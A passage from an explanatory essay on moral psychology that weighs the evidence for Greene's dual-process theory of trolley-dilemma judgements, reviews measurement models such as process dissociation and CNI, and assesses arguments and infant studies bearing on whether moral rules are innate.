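The first apparent evidence came from the 2001 experiment, in which people took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them. McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalysed these response times dilemma by dilemma and found that, in a few of the personal dilemmas, fewer than 5% of participants had approved of the act. Without those dilemmas, the delay in approving disappeared, though people were slower over personal dilemmas than impersonal ones.

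An invented example shows how a few stories can create such a delay. Suppose a participant spends 7 seconds on each of ten real dilemmas, approving in five and rejecting in five. She also reads five stories in which someone does something terrible for a trivial reason, and she rejects each in 4 seconds. Her approvals average 7 seconds and her rejections 5.5, although she took equally long to approve and to reject in the real dilemmas.

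Greene called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work". He added that Liane Young had already found the same problem, and that her discovery had partly prompted him and his colleagues to run a new experiment on mental load.

### Slower under load, but not rarer

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, gave 82 people high-conflict personal dilemmas, leaving out the stories that almost everyone rejects. The text appeared one character at a time while a stream of digits scrolled beneath it. In the load condition, participants also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5.

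Cognitive load slowed utilitarian answers by an average of 0.75 seconds and had no significant effect on the speed of deontological ones. It did not change the share of utilitarian answers.

The selective slowing is good evidence for Greene's theory, because a general distraction should have slowed both kinds of answer. The unchanged share of utilitarian answers supports it less. Greene and colleagues had predicted slower utilitarian answers, fewer of them, or both, so their prediction was fairly easy to satisfy. Perhaps watching for a 5 was simple enough that people could finish their reasoning by taking slightly longer.

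Some later studies with harder tasks found fewer utilitarian answers. Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon (2014) had people remember a pattern of dots while they judged whether to kill one person to save others. A complicated pattern made people less willing to kill one to save five, but had no effect when the act would save five hundred. The researchers concluded that the utilitarian answer takes less mental effort when the benefit is very large.

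Quinlan and Cohen report a competing interpretation of these results. The number of lives saved affected people's answers only under heavy load, but if comparing numbers takes effort, load should make people less sensitive to them. Trémolière and Bonnefon could reply that under light load, most people who would ever approve already did so to save five lives.

It is difficult to impair reasoning without also changing emotion. Bialek and Terbeck (2016), in *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?*, cite a study in which people who had drunk alcohol tended to give more utilitarian answers. Alcohol impairs controlled thought, so on a simple version of the prediction they should have given fewer. But alcohol also seems to weaken people's emotional response to causing harm, which on Greene's theory would make utilitarian answers more likely.

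### Answering in a hurry

In 2011, Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig tested the effect of time pressure on 67 people. In a second experiment, they told 80 people either to answer quickly or to deliberate. Participants who had to hurry gave more deontological answers to high-conflict personal dilemmas, but not to impersonal or low-conflict ones. Greene would expect this pattern, but the samples were small.

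A much larger study, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), found that neither time pressure nor mental load affected moral judgements. It tested more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States on four dilemmas: the switch and footbridge cases, a lifeboat case and a version of Foot's hospital case. In one experiment, participants answered either under time pressure or after a compulsory delay. A separate experiment tested the effect of mental load.

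Greene would expect a clear effect only in the footbridge and lifeboat cases, which made up half of the dilemmas. But the wider evidence also suggests that any effect is small. In 68 studies with 14,003 participants, researchers encouraged reasoning with instructions or delays, or hindered it with cognitive load, time pressure or fatigue. On average, people with more opportunity to reason gave answers that were 0.06 standard deviations more utilitarian, a difference just short of statistical significance. An effect of this size would raise approval of an act from 50% to just under 53%.

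The average effect was 0.03 in studies that used only personal dilemmas, where Greene expects the clearest effect. Small studies with unfavourable results also seem to be missing from the literature, and one standard correction for this brings the overall average to −0.02. Studies that confirmed that their manipulation had worked were more favourable to Greene, with an average of 0.11. This was statistically significant but would raise approval only from 50% to about 55%.

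These averages make it unlikely that a little extra time or attention changes many people's verdicts. They do not contradict the 2008 result, because they concern which answers people gave, not how long they took. Some of the manipulations may also not have isolated the effect of deliberation. A participant with a short deadline may misread the story, and one who reads it at leisure before the clock starts may already have finished reasoning.

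### Answering twice

Comparing groups does not reveal whether any individual changed their mind. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) therefore had each participant answer the same dilemma twice. Participants first gave the answer that came to mind, and could then think it over before giving a final one. To limit deliberation on the first answer, the researchers set a deadline and had participants remember a pattern of dots.

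If reasoning produces utilitarian answers by correcting a deontological intuition, people who end with a utilitarian answer should usually have started with a deontological one. Quinlan and Cohen give approximate figures for the three commonest patterns, and the fourth is the remainder:

| First answer | Final answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 74% |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | 11% |
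| Deontological | Deontological | 10% |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | 5% |

In 87.5% of the cases where the final answer was utilitarian, the participant's first answer was utilitarian too. Most utilitarian answers in this research therefore did not come from slowly correcting a deontological intuition. Bialek and Terbeck report evidence that people who give deontological answers are still sensitive to consequences, even under mental load. People seem able to take in the number of lives at stake quickly and without much effort.

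The responses that changed still offer Greene some support. About twice as many changed from deontological to utilitarian as changed the other way, whereas the numbers should have been roughly equal if people were merely inconsistent. Reflection raised the share of utilitarian answers from about 79% to 85%.

The high share at the first stage also suggests that the sacrifice in most of these dilemmas was much easier to approve of than the one in the footbridge case. The sequential account should do best in dilemmas where most people's first answer is deontological, so these totals are not the fairest test of it. But it cannot be a general account of how people reach utilitarian answers.

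### Do better reasoners give more utilitarian answers?

Correlations between thinking style and moral judgement offer Greene more support. Studies summarised in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* link utilitarian answers to enjoyment of deliberate thought, working memory capacity and scores on the cognitive reflection test, which uses problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

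Some of the correlations are not secure. Greene cites a 2008 study by Adam Moore and colleagues as evidence about working memory, but Tinghög and colleagues report that the study found no general effect among its 113 participants. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) measured intelligence in three studies with 675 participants in total and found no association with utilitarian answers (correlation −0.02). Perhaps a willingness to question one's first thought matters more than the ability to solve hard problems.

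Even a reliable correlation would not show that people reason their way to a utilitarian answer during the experiment. The psychologist Jonathan Baron argues that people who do well on the reflection test tend to be open-minded thinkers who were already committed to a utilitarian approach. Someone who thought hard about such questions years ago may now answer them without deliberating.

Some experimental evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Joseph Paxton and colleagues found that people gave more utilitarian answers if they took the reflection test before judging the dilemmas, and a short test is unlikely to change anyone's moral philosophy. But the average effect in the literature this experiment belongs to is close to zero.

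Greene found a similar difference between people in his own load data. Without load, participants who often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than deontological ones, while participants who rarely gave utilitarian answers were slower to give them, as he had originally predicted. He suggested that some additional process, which he did not identify, speeds up utilitarian answers in the first group, and that an expanded theory could allow for these differences. Load slowed the utilitarian answers of both groups, which supports his claim that these answers use limited resources even when they are quick.

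### One process that compares values

People also take longer over any decision when the options are closely matched or when they choose an option they rarely choose. Tinghög and colleagues describe work by Baron and others that found deontological answers are usually faster in dilemmas like the footbridge case, where they are also more common. In dilemmas where the two answers are equally likely, the difference in speed disappears. Baron and Burcu Gürçay later analysed 26 experiments and found that response time did not reliably predict which answer people gave. They proposed that both answers come to mind at the start and compete.

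Dale Cohen and Minjung Ahn (2016) went further and replaced the two kinds of reasoning with a single process. In their model, people try to save whichever person or group seems more valuable to them. The perceived value of each option fluctuates from moment to moment, so the mind gathers impressions until one option is far enough ahead. People decide quickly and consistently when the options' ranges of perceived value barely overlap, and more slowly and less consistently when they overlap a lot.

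Suppose, with invented numbers, that saving one stranger has an average value of 10, saving two 11 and saving fifty 15. A person's impressions fluctuate around these averages, so only six in ten favour saving two over one, but nine in ten favour saving fifty over one. Each impression moves the decision one step towards the option it favours, and the person decides when either option is three steps ahead.

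Quinlan and Cohen attribute people's reluctance to push to a bias, such as a starting point closer to inaction. If the decision starts two steps towards inaction, the person needs only one more step to refuse but a net five steps the other way to approve.

| Choice | Starting point | Share who save the larger group | Average number of impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty or one | Neutral | 99.9% | 4 |
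| Two or one | Neutral | 77% | 8 |
| Two or one, by pushing | Two steps towards inaction | 37% | 11 to approve, 3 to refuse |

In this example, people are slow to approve of pushing and quick to refuse, although the same process produces both answers, so the delay Greene originally looked for would not have distinguished his theory from this one. The model also explains why frequent utilitarians give utilitarian answers quickly, since their starting point may be closer to action.

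Quinlan and Cohen say the model accounts for over 90% of the variation in experimental data, though Cohen helped to develop it. The model also makes more definite predictions than the dual-process theory. With the same bias, it predicts that 89% of people in the example would push one person to save fifty, so it needs a much stronger bias if most people still refuse when many lives are at stake. A strong bias against pushing people but not against using switches starts to look the same as Greene's automatic response.

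The 2008 load result is also hard for the model to explain. If load made people's impressions noisier, it would slow approvals of the push in the example more than refusals, but it would also make approvals rarer. Greene and colleagues found no change in the share of approvals.

In his 2023 article *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene conceded that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks they engage two processes, one emotional and one rational, and his main evidence is the patients with brain damage. A defender of the single-process model could describe damage to the vmPFC as moving the starting point back towards neutral, which would fit the patients' answers about as well. But Greene's theory predicted which kind of damage would have this effect, while a defender of the single-process model would have to add that detail afterwards.

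## What answers to sacrificial dilemmas measure

Most experiments on the dual-process theory record only whether a person approves of a harm, so they do not distinguish between very different reasons for approving. A person may approve of pushing the man off the footbridge because they care a great deal about the five workmen, or because they do not much mind killing somebody.

In 2011, the psychologists Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro found that people with more antisocial personality traits gave more utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas. Several other studies found the same for psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse and manipulativeness. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) suggest that people with these traits probably answer this way because they care less than others about causing harm, not because they care more about maximising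 wellbeing.

Takamatsu (2018), in *Turning off the empathy switch*, asked 170 people how much they empathised with each party in six dilemmas. Those who felt less empathy for the victim were more willing to sacrifice him, but their general empathy, measured by questionnaire, did not predict their choices. In an earlier study of 275 people, the direction of the relationship between empathy and willingness to sacrifice depended on the dilemma. Low empathy predicted willingness to push the man off the footbridge, but people who reported more empathy were more willing to make the sacrifice in a lifeboat case where it would also save their own life.

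### Concern for everyone or indifference to one

Utilitarianism requires people to promote everyone's welfare impartially. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* that someone can reject a rule against killing without accepting such a demanding requirement. Like a utilitarian, an egoist weighs costs and benefits and ignores conventional rules, but he counts only the costs and benefits to himself.

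In their first study, 194 Americans judged four personal dilemmas and rated how acceptable it was to break ordinary business ethics, for example by padding an expense account by about $3,000 a year. People who gave more utilitarian answers were more lenient about such conduct (correlation 0.25) and scored higher on psychopathy (0.29).

A sincere utilitarian might also reject some conventional rules, so the second study measured concern for others more directly. The researchers asked 283 people to imagine receiving a $100 bonus and to say how much they would give anonymously to a charity for people in poor countries. Participants also reported how closely they identified with people all over the world, and whether they agreed that an action is irrational unless it serves one's own interests. In four of the eight dilemmas they judged, the sacrifice would benefit the participant as well as other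 people.

| Measure | Correlation with utilitarian answers when the participant also benefits | Correlation when only others benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Agreement that only self-interested action is rational | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Size of the imagined donation | −0.18 | −0.04 |
| Identification with all humanity | −0.10 | −0.09 |

Kahane and his colleagues concluded that utilitarian answers often come from "a calculating, egoist, and broadly amoral outlook". The right-hand column supports a weaker conclusion. When only other people stood to benefit, as in the footbridge case, utilitarian answers were almost unrelated to egoism or to the size of the donation, and psychopathy accounted for less than 3% of the variation in them. The link with selfishness came mostly from dilemmas that gave participants a selfish reason to kill. Still, people who gave utilitarian answers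 did not donate more, as they should have if those answers expressed a general concern for humanity.

*Sidetracked by trolleys*, another of Kahane's papers, adds that people's answers depend heavily on whether the potential victims are compatriots or foreigners, relatives or strangers. An impartial utilitarian would treat all these victims alike.

Kahane and colleagues later developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire based on the two-dimensional model in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018). Its *instrumental harm* subscale measures how far people accept harming some people to help a greater number. The *impartial beneficence* subscale measures how far they think everyone's welfare matters equally, however distant the person. A strict utilitarian would score high on both, but the two subscales may reflect opposing traits. Psychopathy, which is associated with accepting sacrifices,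 is also associated with a smaller amygdala and difficulty recognising fearful faces. People who had given a kidney to a stranger had a larger right amygdala than other people and were better at recognising fear.

Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood, Greene and colleagues (2018) replied to the 2015 paper in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. They said that they had never meant "utilitarian" to describe a person's motives or philosophy. In their usage, a selfish person who approves of the push still gives a utilitarian answer, so much of the disagreement is about what the word means.

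They also disputed what the evidence showed about motives. In two of their seven studies, philosophers who considered themselves utilitarians or consequentialists (who judge acts by their consequences) were especially likely to endorse sacrifices. This confirms that the dilemmas have some connection to utilitarian philosophy. But other people may give the same answers for quite different reasons, as noted in a contribution to the online *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*.

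The other five studies tested members of the public. With the usual scoring, Conway and colleagues reproduced many of the 2015 findings. They then measured people's willingness to cause harm separately from their response to its benefits, and found that antisocial people were less inclined to reject harm but no more inclined to maximise welfare. They also found evidence that ordinary people's utilitarian answers partly reflect a moral concern to minimise harm.

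### Process dissociation

Conway and colleagues used a method called process dissociation. According to *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, it comes from memory research and compares situations in which two influences favour the same response with situations in which they favour different ones. Conway and Bertram Gawronski first applied it to moral dilemmas in 2013, using 20 of them.

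Each dilemma comes in two versions. In *Effect of subclinical depression on moral judgment dilemmas*, Yin, Hong and colleagues (2022) give the example of a driver who is about to hit a young mother and her child. In one version, the driver can swerve and hit an elderly woman instead, so concern for the number of lives favours swerving and aversion to harm opposes it. In the other, swerving would kill a group of schoolchildren, so both considerations oppose it.

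The calculation treats each answer as the result of up to two steps. With probability *U*, the person gives whichever answer has the better outcome. If outcomes do not decide the matter, the person rejects the harm with probability *D*, and otherwise accepts it. This gives two equations:

rejection when harm brings no overall benefit = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

rejection when harm brings an overall benefit = (1 − *U*) × *D*

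Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second by (1 − *U*) gives *D*. Suppose Anna rejects 90% of the harms that bring no overall benefit and 50% of the harms that bring one. Her *U* is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and her *D* is 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.83.

Ben and Clara, also invented, each approve of 70% of the beneficial harms. Under the usual scoring, they would count as equally utilitarian, and more utilitarian than Anna.

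| | Rejects harm with no overall benefit | Rejects harm with an overall benefit | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Clara | 94% | 30% | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Ben responds to benefits no more than Anna does, but he is less reluctant to cause harm and accepts nearly a third of the harms that do no overall good. Clara is as reluctant as Anna but responds more to benefits. Conway and colleagues found that antisocial people, like Ben, are less reluctant than others to cause harm but no more responsive to benefits.

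Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern with depression. Among 1,775 Chinese students, those with more depressive symptoms gave slightly more utilitarian answers (correlation 0.11). *D* was lower in 35 students with marked symptoms than in 35 with few or none, which suggests that students with marked symptoms object less to harm, rather than care more about outcomes.

Patil et al. (2021) used the method to defend the dual-process theory. In eight studies, people with better reasoning ability and a more reflective style of thinking preferred utilitarian solutions more strongly but were no less concerned about harm. Weaker concern about harm therefore cannot explain why good reasoners give utilitarian answers.

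### Consequences, norms and inaction

Even with process dissociation, someone who dislikes intervening at all will look like a deontologist, because in most dilemmas the utilitarian answer is to do something and the deontological answer is to do nothing. Gawronski and Ng illustrate this with a man who is about to fall off the footbridge into the path of the trolley. His body would stop it and save the five, but a bystander could grab his arm. Someone who refuses to push the man because killing is wrong should presumably grab his arm, while someone who prefers to stay out of things will neither push nor grab.

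Gawronski and others introduced the CNI model in 2017 to separate these cases. *C* stands for sensitivity to consequences, *N* for sensitivity to moral norms, and *I* for a general preference for inaction. The dilemmas are loosely based on real events, and each comes in four versions. In one, a hospital director in a developing country is treating a foreign student who has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the director considers giving her a medicine that will stop the virus from spreading but kill her. In the other two, the director considers sending her home for treatment that will save her but may spread the virus. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other.

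In the model, a person does whatever has the better overall consequences with probability *C*. If not, the person follows the relevant norm with probability *N*; the norm forbids killing the student and requires saving her. If neither happens, the person does nothing with probability *I* and otherwise acts. The last column below gives the results for an invented person with *C* = 0.30, *N* = 0.40 and *I* = 0.60.

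| Proposed action | Effect of the virus | Better consequences | Norm | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal medicine | Deadly | Act | Do not act | 47% |
| Give the fatal medicine | Cramps | Do not act | Do not act | 17% |
| Send her home | Cramps | Act | Act | 75% |
| Send her home | Deadly | Do not act | Act | 45% |

In the top row, the person acts if consequences determine the choice (0.30), or if neither consequences nor norms determine it and the person does not default to inaction (0.70 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.17).

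Researchers work backwards from the answers to the parameters. Only the consequences differ between the two medicine cases, so the difference between 47% and 17% gives *C* = 0.30. The case with 17% and the case in the bottom row have different norms, but inaction has the better consequences in both. Their results differ by 28 points, and dividing that by the 70% of occasions on which consequences do not decide the answer gives *N* = 0.40. The remaining answers then give *I*. Real data never fit this neatly, so researchers use a computer to find the values that fit best.

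Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants in total. Their most striking result concerns psychopathy:

| | *C* | *N* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.16 |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Acceptance of instrumental harm | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.44 | −0.13 |

On average across studies, psychopathic traits correlated with much lower sensitivity to norms and, if anything, slightly lower sensitivity to consequences. People with more of these traits give more utilitarian answers to trolley cases because they give less weight to the norm against killing and are readier to act, both of which favour pushing someone in front of the trolley. This agrees with Conway and colleagues' conclusion that psychopathy does not make people care more about the greater good.

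The row on cognitive reflection fits Greene's theory less well. It combines studies of time pressure, mental load, thinking style and instructions to reason. More reflection went with slightly more sensitivity to consequences, as he would expect, but also with slightly more sensitivity to norms. Patil and colleagues found no such link between reasoning and concern about harm. The results may differ because *D* measures only the rejection of harmful acts, while a high *N* also requires people to act when a norm calls for it. People who think harder might well remember a duty to rescue without seeing killing as any worse.

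Impartial beneficence on the Oxford scale had no significant relation to *C* either. Gawronski and Ng take this and the instrumental harm result as a sign that people's professed concern for the greater good does not reliably predict their choices. But impartial beneficence is largely about what people owe to distant strangers, and someone can believe in giving generously to them without having a settled view about which of two groups of strangers should die.

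The parameters also differ in how reliably researchers can measure them. When people retook the test a month later, their scores from the two sittings correlated at 0.81 for *C* and 0.84 for *N*, but only 0.41 for *I*. A study that finds no effect on *I* may therefore have measured it badly.

### The objection from Quinlan and Cohen

Quinlan and Cohen, who favour the single-process account in which people save whichever group seems more valuable, think that this whole line of research begs the question. They argue that researchers can read a person's reasoning from an answer only if three assumptions hold:

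- *Exclusivity*: people use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning.
- *Prescription*: each kind of reasoning always favours the same answer.
- *Infallibility*: people carry out the reasoning without mistakes.

If half the participants in an experiment approve of diverting the trolley, the usual conclusion that half of them reasoned as utilitarians depends on both exclusivity and infallibility. If exclusivity is false, the participants may have answered at random or asked what a virtuous person would do. If infallibility is false, they may all have reasoned as utilitarians but made many mistakes.

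Kahane and Nicholas Shackel found evidence against the prescriptive assumption in particular. They showed five professional philosophers the dilemmas that Koenigs and colleagues had given to vmPFC patients. The philosophers thought that only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones involved a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

The charge of circularity is strongest against the early brain-imaging studies. In 2004, Greene and colleagues found more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when people approved of a harm. Unless those people were using utilitarian reasoning, this finding does not support the theory that such reasoning produces approval. Researchers cannot claim to have discovered that approval reflects utilitarian reasoning if they assumed it when labelling the answers.

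Quinlan and Cohen go too far, though, when they say that no task built on these labels can test the theory. Researchers can label an answer by what the person approved of without assuming anything about how the person reached it. The theory makes predictions about those answers, for instance that mental load will make approval slower or rarer, and these predictions can fail. Quinlan and Cohen themselves list several such failures, which they could not do if the theory were unfalsifiable. They have a better case when they challenge the theory's defenders to specify a pattern of data that all of them would accept as refuting it, since the defenders have not settled what engages emotion.

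They extend the argument to process dissociation and the CNI model, where the interpretation of the parameters matters. Conway et al. (2024), in *Is it fair to kill one to save five*, say that *U* and *D* reflect patterns of responding, not psychological mechanisms or philosophical commitments. Gawronski and Ng say the same of *C*, *N* and *I*. On this reading, *U* measures only how much a person's answers change when the benefits change, without assuming that utilitarian reasoning caused the change.

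But researchers do not always keep to this reading. Yin and colleagues, for example, associate *D* with emotional processing and *U* with cognitive processing. Those associations need separate evidence, such as the independent tests of reasoning that Patil and colleagues used.

The point about infallibility also causes trouble for the calculation itself. Imagine someone who judges purely by outcomes but slips up on one dilemma in five. She rejects 80% of the harms with no overall benefit and 20% of the beneficial ones, so her *U* is 0.60 and her *D* is 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.50. She has no aversion to harm at all, yet she gets the same *D* as Ben. (In fact, any rate of random slips below one in two gives her a *D* of 0.50.)

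The CNI model describes her better. She acts in 80% of the cases where acting is best and 20% of the others, whatever the norm, which gives *C* = 0.60, *N* = 0 and *I* = 0.50. The values of *N* and *I* correctly show that she ignores norms and has no preference for inaction. But her *C* still suggests that she disregarded consequences 40% of the time, when she was always trying to act on them.

The CNI model is also easier to test. Process dissociation calculates two parameters from two rejection rates, so it can fit nearly any pair of rates. The CNI model uses three parameters to account for four rates, so it can fit badly, though in most studies it has fitted adequately. Even a good fit would not show that people go through the steps in the model's tree, because someone who weighs consequences against norms in every case could give much the same answers as someone who follows one or the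 other.

### From answers to conduct

All these methods use imaginary cases, and people's answers also depend on the kind of question asked. Gawronski and Ng found that people asked whether they would do something were less sensitive to norms, but more reluctant to act, than people asked whether it was acceptable. In an ordinary trolley case, these two effects push answers in opposite directions, so an experimenter could easily miss both.

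In their second study, Kahane and colleagues found that participants with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they could actually carry out the sacrifice, even after the researchers adjusted for how wrong participants thought it was and whether they endorsed it. These answers were only participants' predictions about their own behaviour.

Quinlan and Cohen describe a 2018 experiment in which Dries Bostyn and two colleagues set up a real dilemma with mice. Some participants faced two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other just one. The experimenters said that the five mice would receive a painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to divert it to the single mouse. Other participants only read a description of this situation and said what they would do.

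Among those who read the description, 34% chose to leave the five mice to be shocked, compared with 16% of those facing the cages. Participants had earlier filled in questionnaires, some measuring traits that go with utilitarian answers to hypothetical dilemmas, but their responses did not predict who pressed the real button.

This is limited evidence that hypothetical answers are a poor guide to conduct. When 84% of people do the same thing, a questionnaire has little variation to predict. Giving a mouse a non-lethal shock is also very different from killing a man. Pressing a button resembles the switch case much more than the footbridge case, so people who would readily press it might still refuse to push anyone.

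Bostyn and colleagues thought that participants who pressed the button were moved by genuine concern for the greater good rather than by a lack of empathy. Quinlan and Cohen object that this again infers people's reasoning from their answers. They suggest that people use the same decision process in both conditions, and the real situation only shifts their response bias towards acting. This account is simpler, but it does not explain why seeing real mice should make people more willing to act. Without that explanation, it is hard to predict what they would do if the animals or the stakes were different.

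## Are the rules of moral judgement innate or learned?

Even if adults judge acts by unconscious rules about battery, means and side effects, they might have learned all of those rules as children. Mikhail thinks that a significant part of this knowledge is innate. Martin presents Mikhail's case as two inferences to the best explanation. The first is that adults have a moral grammar, because this best explains the pattern of their judgements. The second is that an innate programme helps children acquire this grammar, because this best explains how quickly and easily they do so. The second inference depends on the first, because if adults have no moral grammar, there is nothing for children to acquire.

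### The poverty of the moral stimulus

Mikhail's argument for innateness adapts one that Chomsky made about language. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" might conclude that you form a question by moving the first "is" to the front. That rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children hardly ever make this mistake, yet Chomsky thought they could go through much of childhood without hearing a sentence that would correct it. He concluded that children never seriously consider the simple rule, because they innately expect grammar to depend on the structure of a sentence and not just on the order of its words. (Some linguists reply that children probably hear more of the helpful sentences than Chomsky assumed.)

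The moral version of this *poverty of the stimulus* argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Young children's moral judgements depend on subtle distinctions, such as the one between intended and accidental harm.
2. Children can draw these distinctions only if they have certain concepts and rules.
3. Nobody teaches children these concepts and rules, and the examples they come across are too few and too ambiguous for them to work the rules out with general learning abilities.
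4. If children know something that they could not have learned from experience, at least part of that knowledge is innate.
5. Therefore, part of children's moral knowledge is innate.

Most of the dispute is about the claim that children's experience is too limited to teach them the rules of moral judgement. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) state this conditionally, asking how a child acquires a moral grammar "if her experiences are impoverished relative to the moral judgments she makes".

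The philosopher Chandra Sripada doubted that the rules of moral judgement are innate. Mikhail replied in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008) that Sripada seemed to think children learn a series of simple commands, such as "share your toys" or "don't hit other children". Mikhail thinks even young children's moral knowledge is more like a developed legal code, with abstract theories of crime, tort, contract and agency. He argues that neither explicit instruction nor any known process of imitation or socialisation can explain such knowledge.

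This reply makes the argument depend heavily on how one describes what children know. If they have a theory of tort, it is hard to see where they got it. But a child who protests that her brother "didn't mean to" shows only that she takes intention into account. She may be using something simpler than the law a scholar would use to describe her judgement, much as a fielder can catch a ball without solving the equations of its flight.

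### What young children can tell apart

In *Moral Intuitions and Moral Nativism* (2020), Mikhail reviews evidence for innateness from several fields, including research on what he calls the intuitive jurisprudence of young children. He has relied on findings of this kind since at least 2007. Three- and four-year-olds use an agent's purpose to distinguish two acts with the same result. They also distinguish moral offences, such as theft and battery, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. Four- and five-year-olds think an accomplice deserves a different punishment from the main offender.

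The psychologist Elliot Turiel and others tested whether children separate morality from convention by asking them whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it. Young children tend to say that hitting would still be wrong but that wearing pyjamas would be fine. Adults forbid both and seldom explain that only one prohibition depends on a rule, so nativists, who think morality is partly innate, see the distinction as a good example of knowledge that nobody taught.

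Children do get some evidence that moral offences differ from conventional ones. A child who hits someone usually sees the victim cry, whatever the teacher's rules are, but nobody cries when a child wears pyjamas to school. The developmental psychologist Judith Smetana has also found that mothers talk more about the victim after moral offences and more about rules and disorder after conventional ones. Children might learn the distinction from these differences without anyone stating it.

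The evidence on intention is more complicated than Mikhail's list suggests. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) start from the finding that between the ages of four and eight, children increasingly judge an act by what the agent intended rather than by what happened. This is consistent with the finding about three-year-olds, because a child may notice intention when two acts have the same result but still be swayed by the result when the two conflict, as when one person breaks a window by accident and another tries to break one and misses.

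Cushman and his colleagues asked whether this change occurs because children reorganise their moral concepts or because they get better at other things, such as understanding what people think. They found that children started to rely on intention earlier when judging how naughty someone was than when judging how much punishment the person deserved. Similarly, adults rely partly on outcomes when they decide on punishment but not when they judge whether an act was wrong.

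A nativist can accept a gradual change, because innate traits, such as adult teeth, need not be present at birth. If younger children have the right principle but cannot yet keep track of intentions, Mikhail could attribute their answers to performance. But children could also learn the principle during those four years, since they hear a great deal about whether people did things "on purpose". The age at which an ability appears is therefore weak evidence for either side unless researchers also know what the children have experienced by then.

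The distinction most relevant to Mikhail's own rules is between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Sandra Pellizzoni and colleagues (2010) gave preschool children simplified trolley cases. Most of the children approved of harming one person to save five when it involved no physical contact with the victim, but not when it meant pushing him. Their answers resembled those of adults, though few children that young could have heard a discussion of double effect. But the researchers attributed the pattern to physical contact rather than to the difference between means and side effects, and children have plenty of opportunities to learn that adults disapprove of pushing.

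### Infants who prefer helpers

In 2007, the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants who cannot yet talk already evaluate how people treat each other. If they are right, it is harder to argue that infants learn to do this from what adults tell them. In the study, infants watched a wooden shape with large eyes try and fail to climb a hill. Sometimes a second shape pushed it to the top from behind, and sometimes a third shape pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the infant the second and third shapes and recorded which one the infant reached for.

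All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. When the shape on the hill was an inanimate object that did not try to climb, infants showed no preference for the character that had pushed it up. The researchers concluded that the infants were responding to the helping and not just to upward movement.

Other laboratories had mixed success reproducing the result, and Damian Scarf and colleagues suggested in 2012 that infants might merely have liked watching the climber bounce when it reached the top. ManyBabies, an international collaboration of infant laboratories, later ran a much larger version of the experiment. Its researchers published their methods and predictions in advance and reported the results in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025).

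| | Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom | ManyBabies |
|---|---|---|
| Infants in the main analysis | 28 | 567, across both conditions |
| Age | 6 and 10 months | 5.5 to 10.5 months |
| Laboratories | 1 | 37, on five continents |
| Chose the helper | 93% | 49.34% |
| Chose the character that pushed an inanimate object up | No significant preference | 55.85%, not significantly different from chance |

Sampling error cannot plausibly explain the gap. With 28 infants in the 2007 study, the true rate could be as low as about 77%. If at least half of the 567 infants in the new study saw the social version, its margin of error is at most about six percentage points, so the true rate is unlikely to be above 56%.

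The procedure might have affected the result. The ManyBabies laboratories showed infants recorded videos so that every infant saw the same thing, whereas the original infants watched a live puppet show, and infants often learn less from a screen. The laboratories also excluded 451 of the 1,018 infants they tested. But a preference that nearly every infant shows at a live puppet show and that disappears on video would be a poor basis for claims about an innate moral sense. The ManyBabies researchers conclude that the effect in this task is weaker than earlier work suggested, appears later, or does not exist.

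Infants might still evaluate helping in some other way. Researchers recorded electrical activity from infants' scalps while the infants watched one character help or hinder another who was trying to open a box. A signal associated with social processing was stronger for the hinderers, but there was no sign that the infants were more inclined to approach one character or avoid the other. This suggests that infants can tell helping from hindering, but not that they approve of helping.

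The replication removes a popular reason for thinking that moral evaluation begins before children can have learned much. It is not direct evidence against Mikhail's argument, which relies mostly on children old enough to answer questions. Even the original result would not have established much about moral rules, since a preference for helpful characters could be a preference for useful company.

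### What would make a moral ability innate

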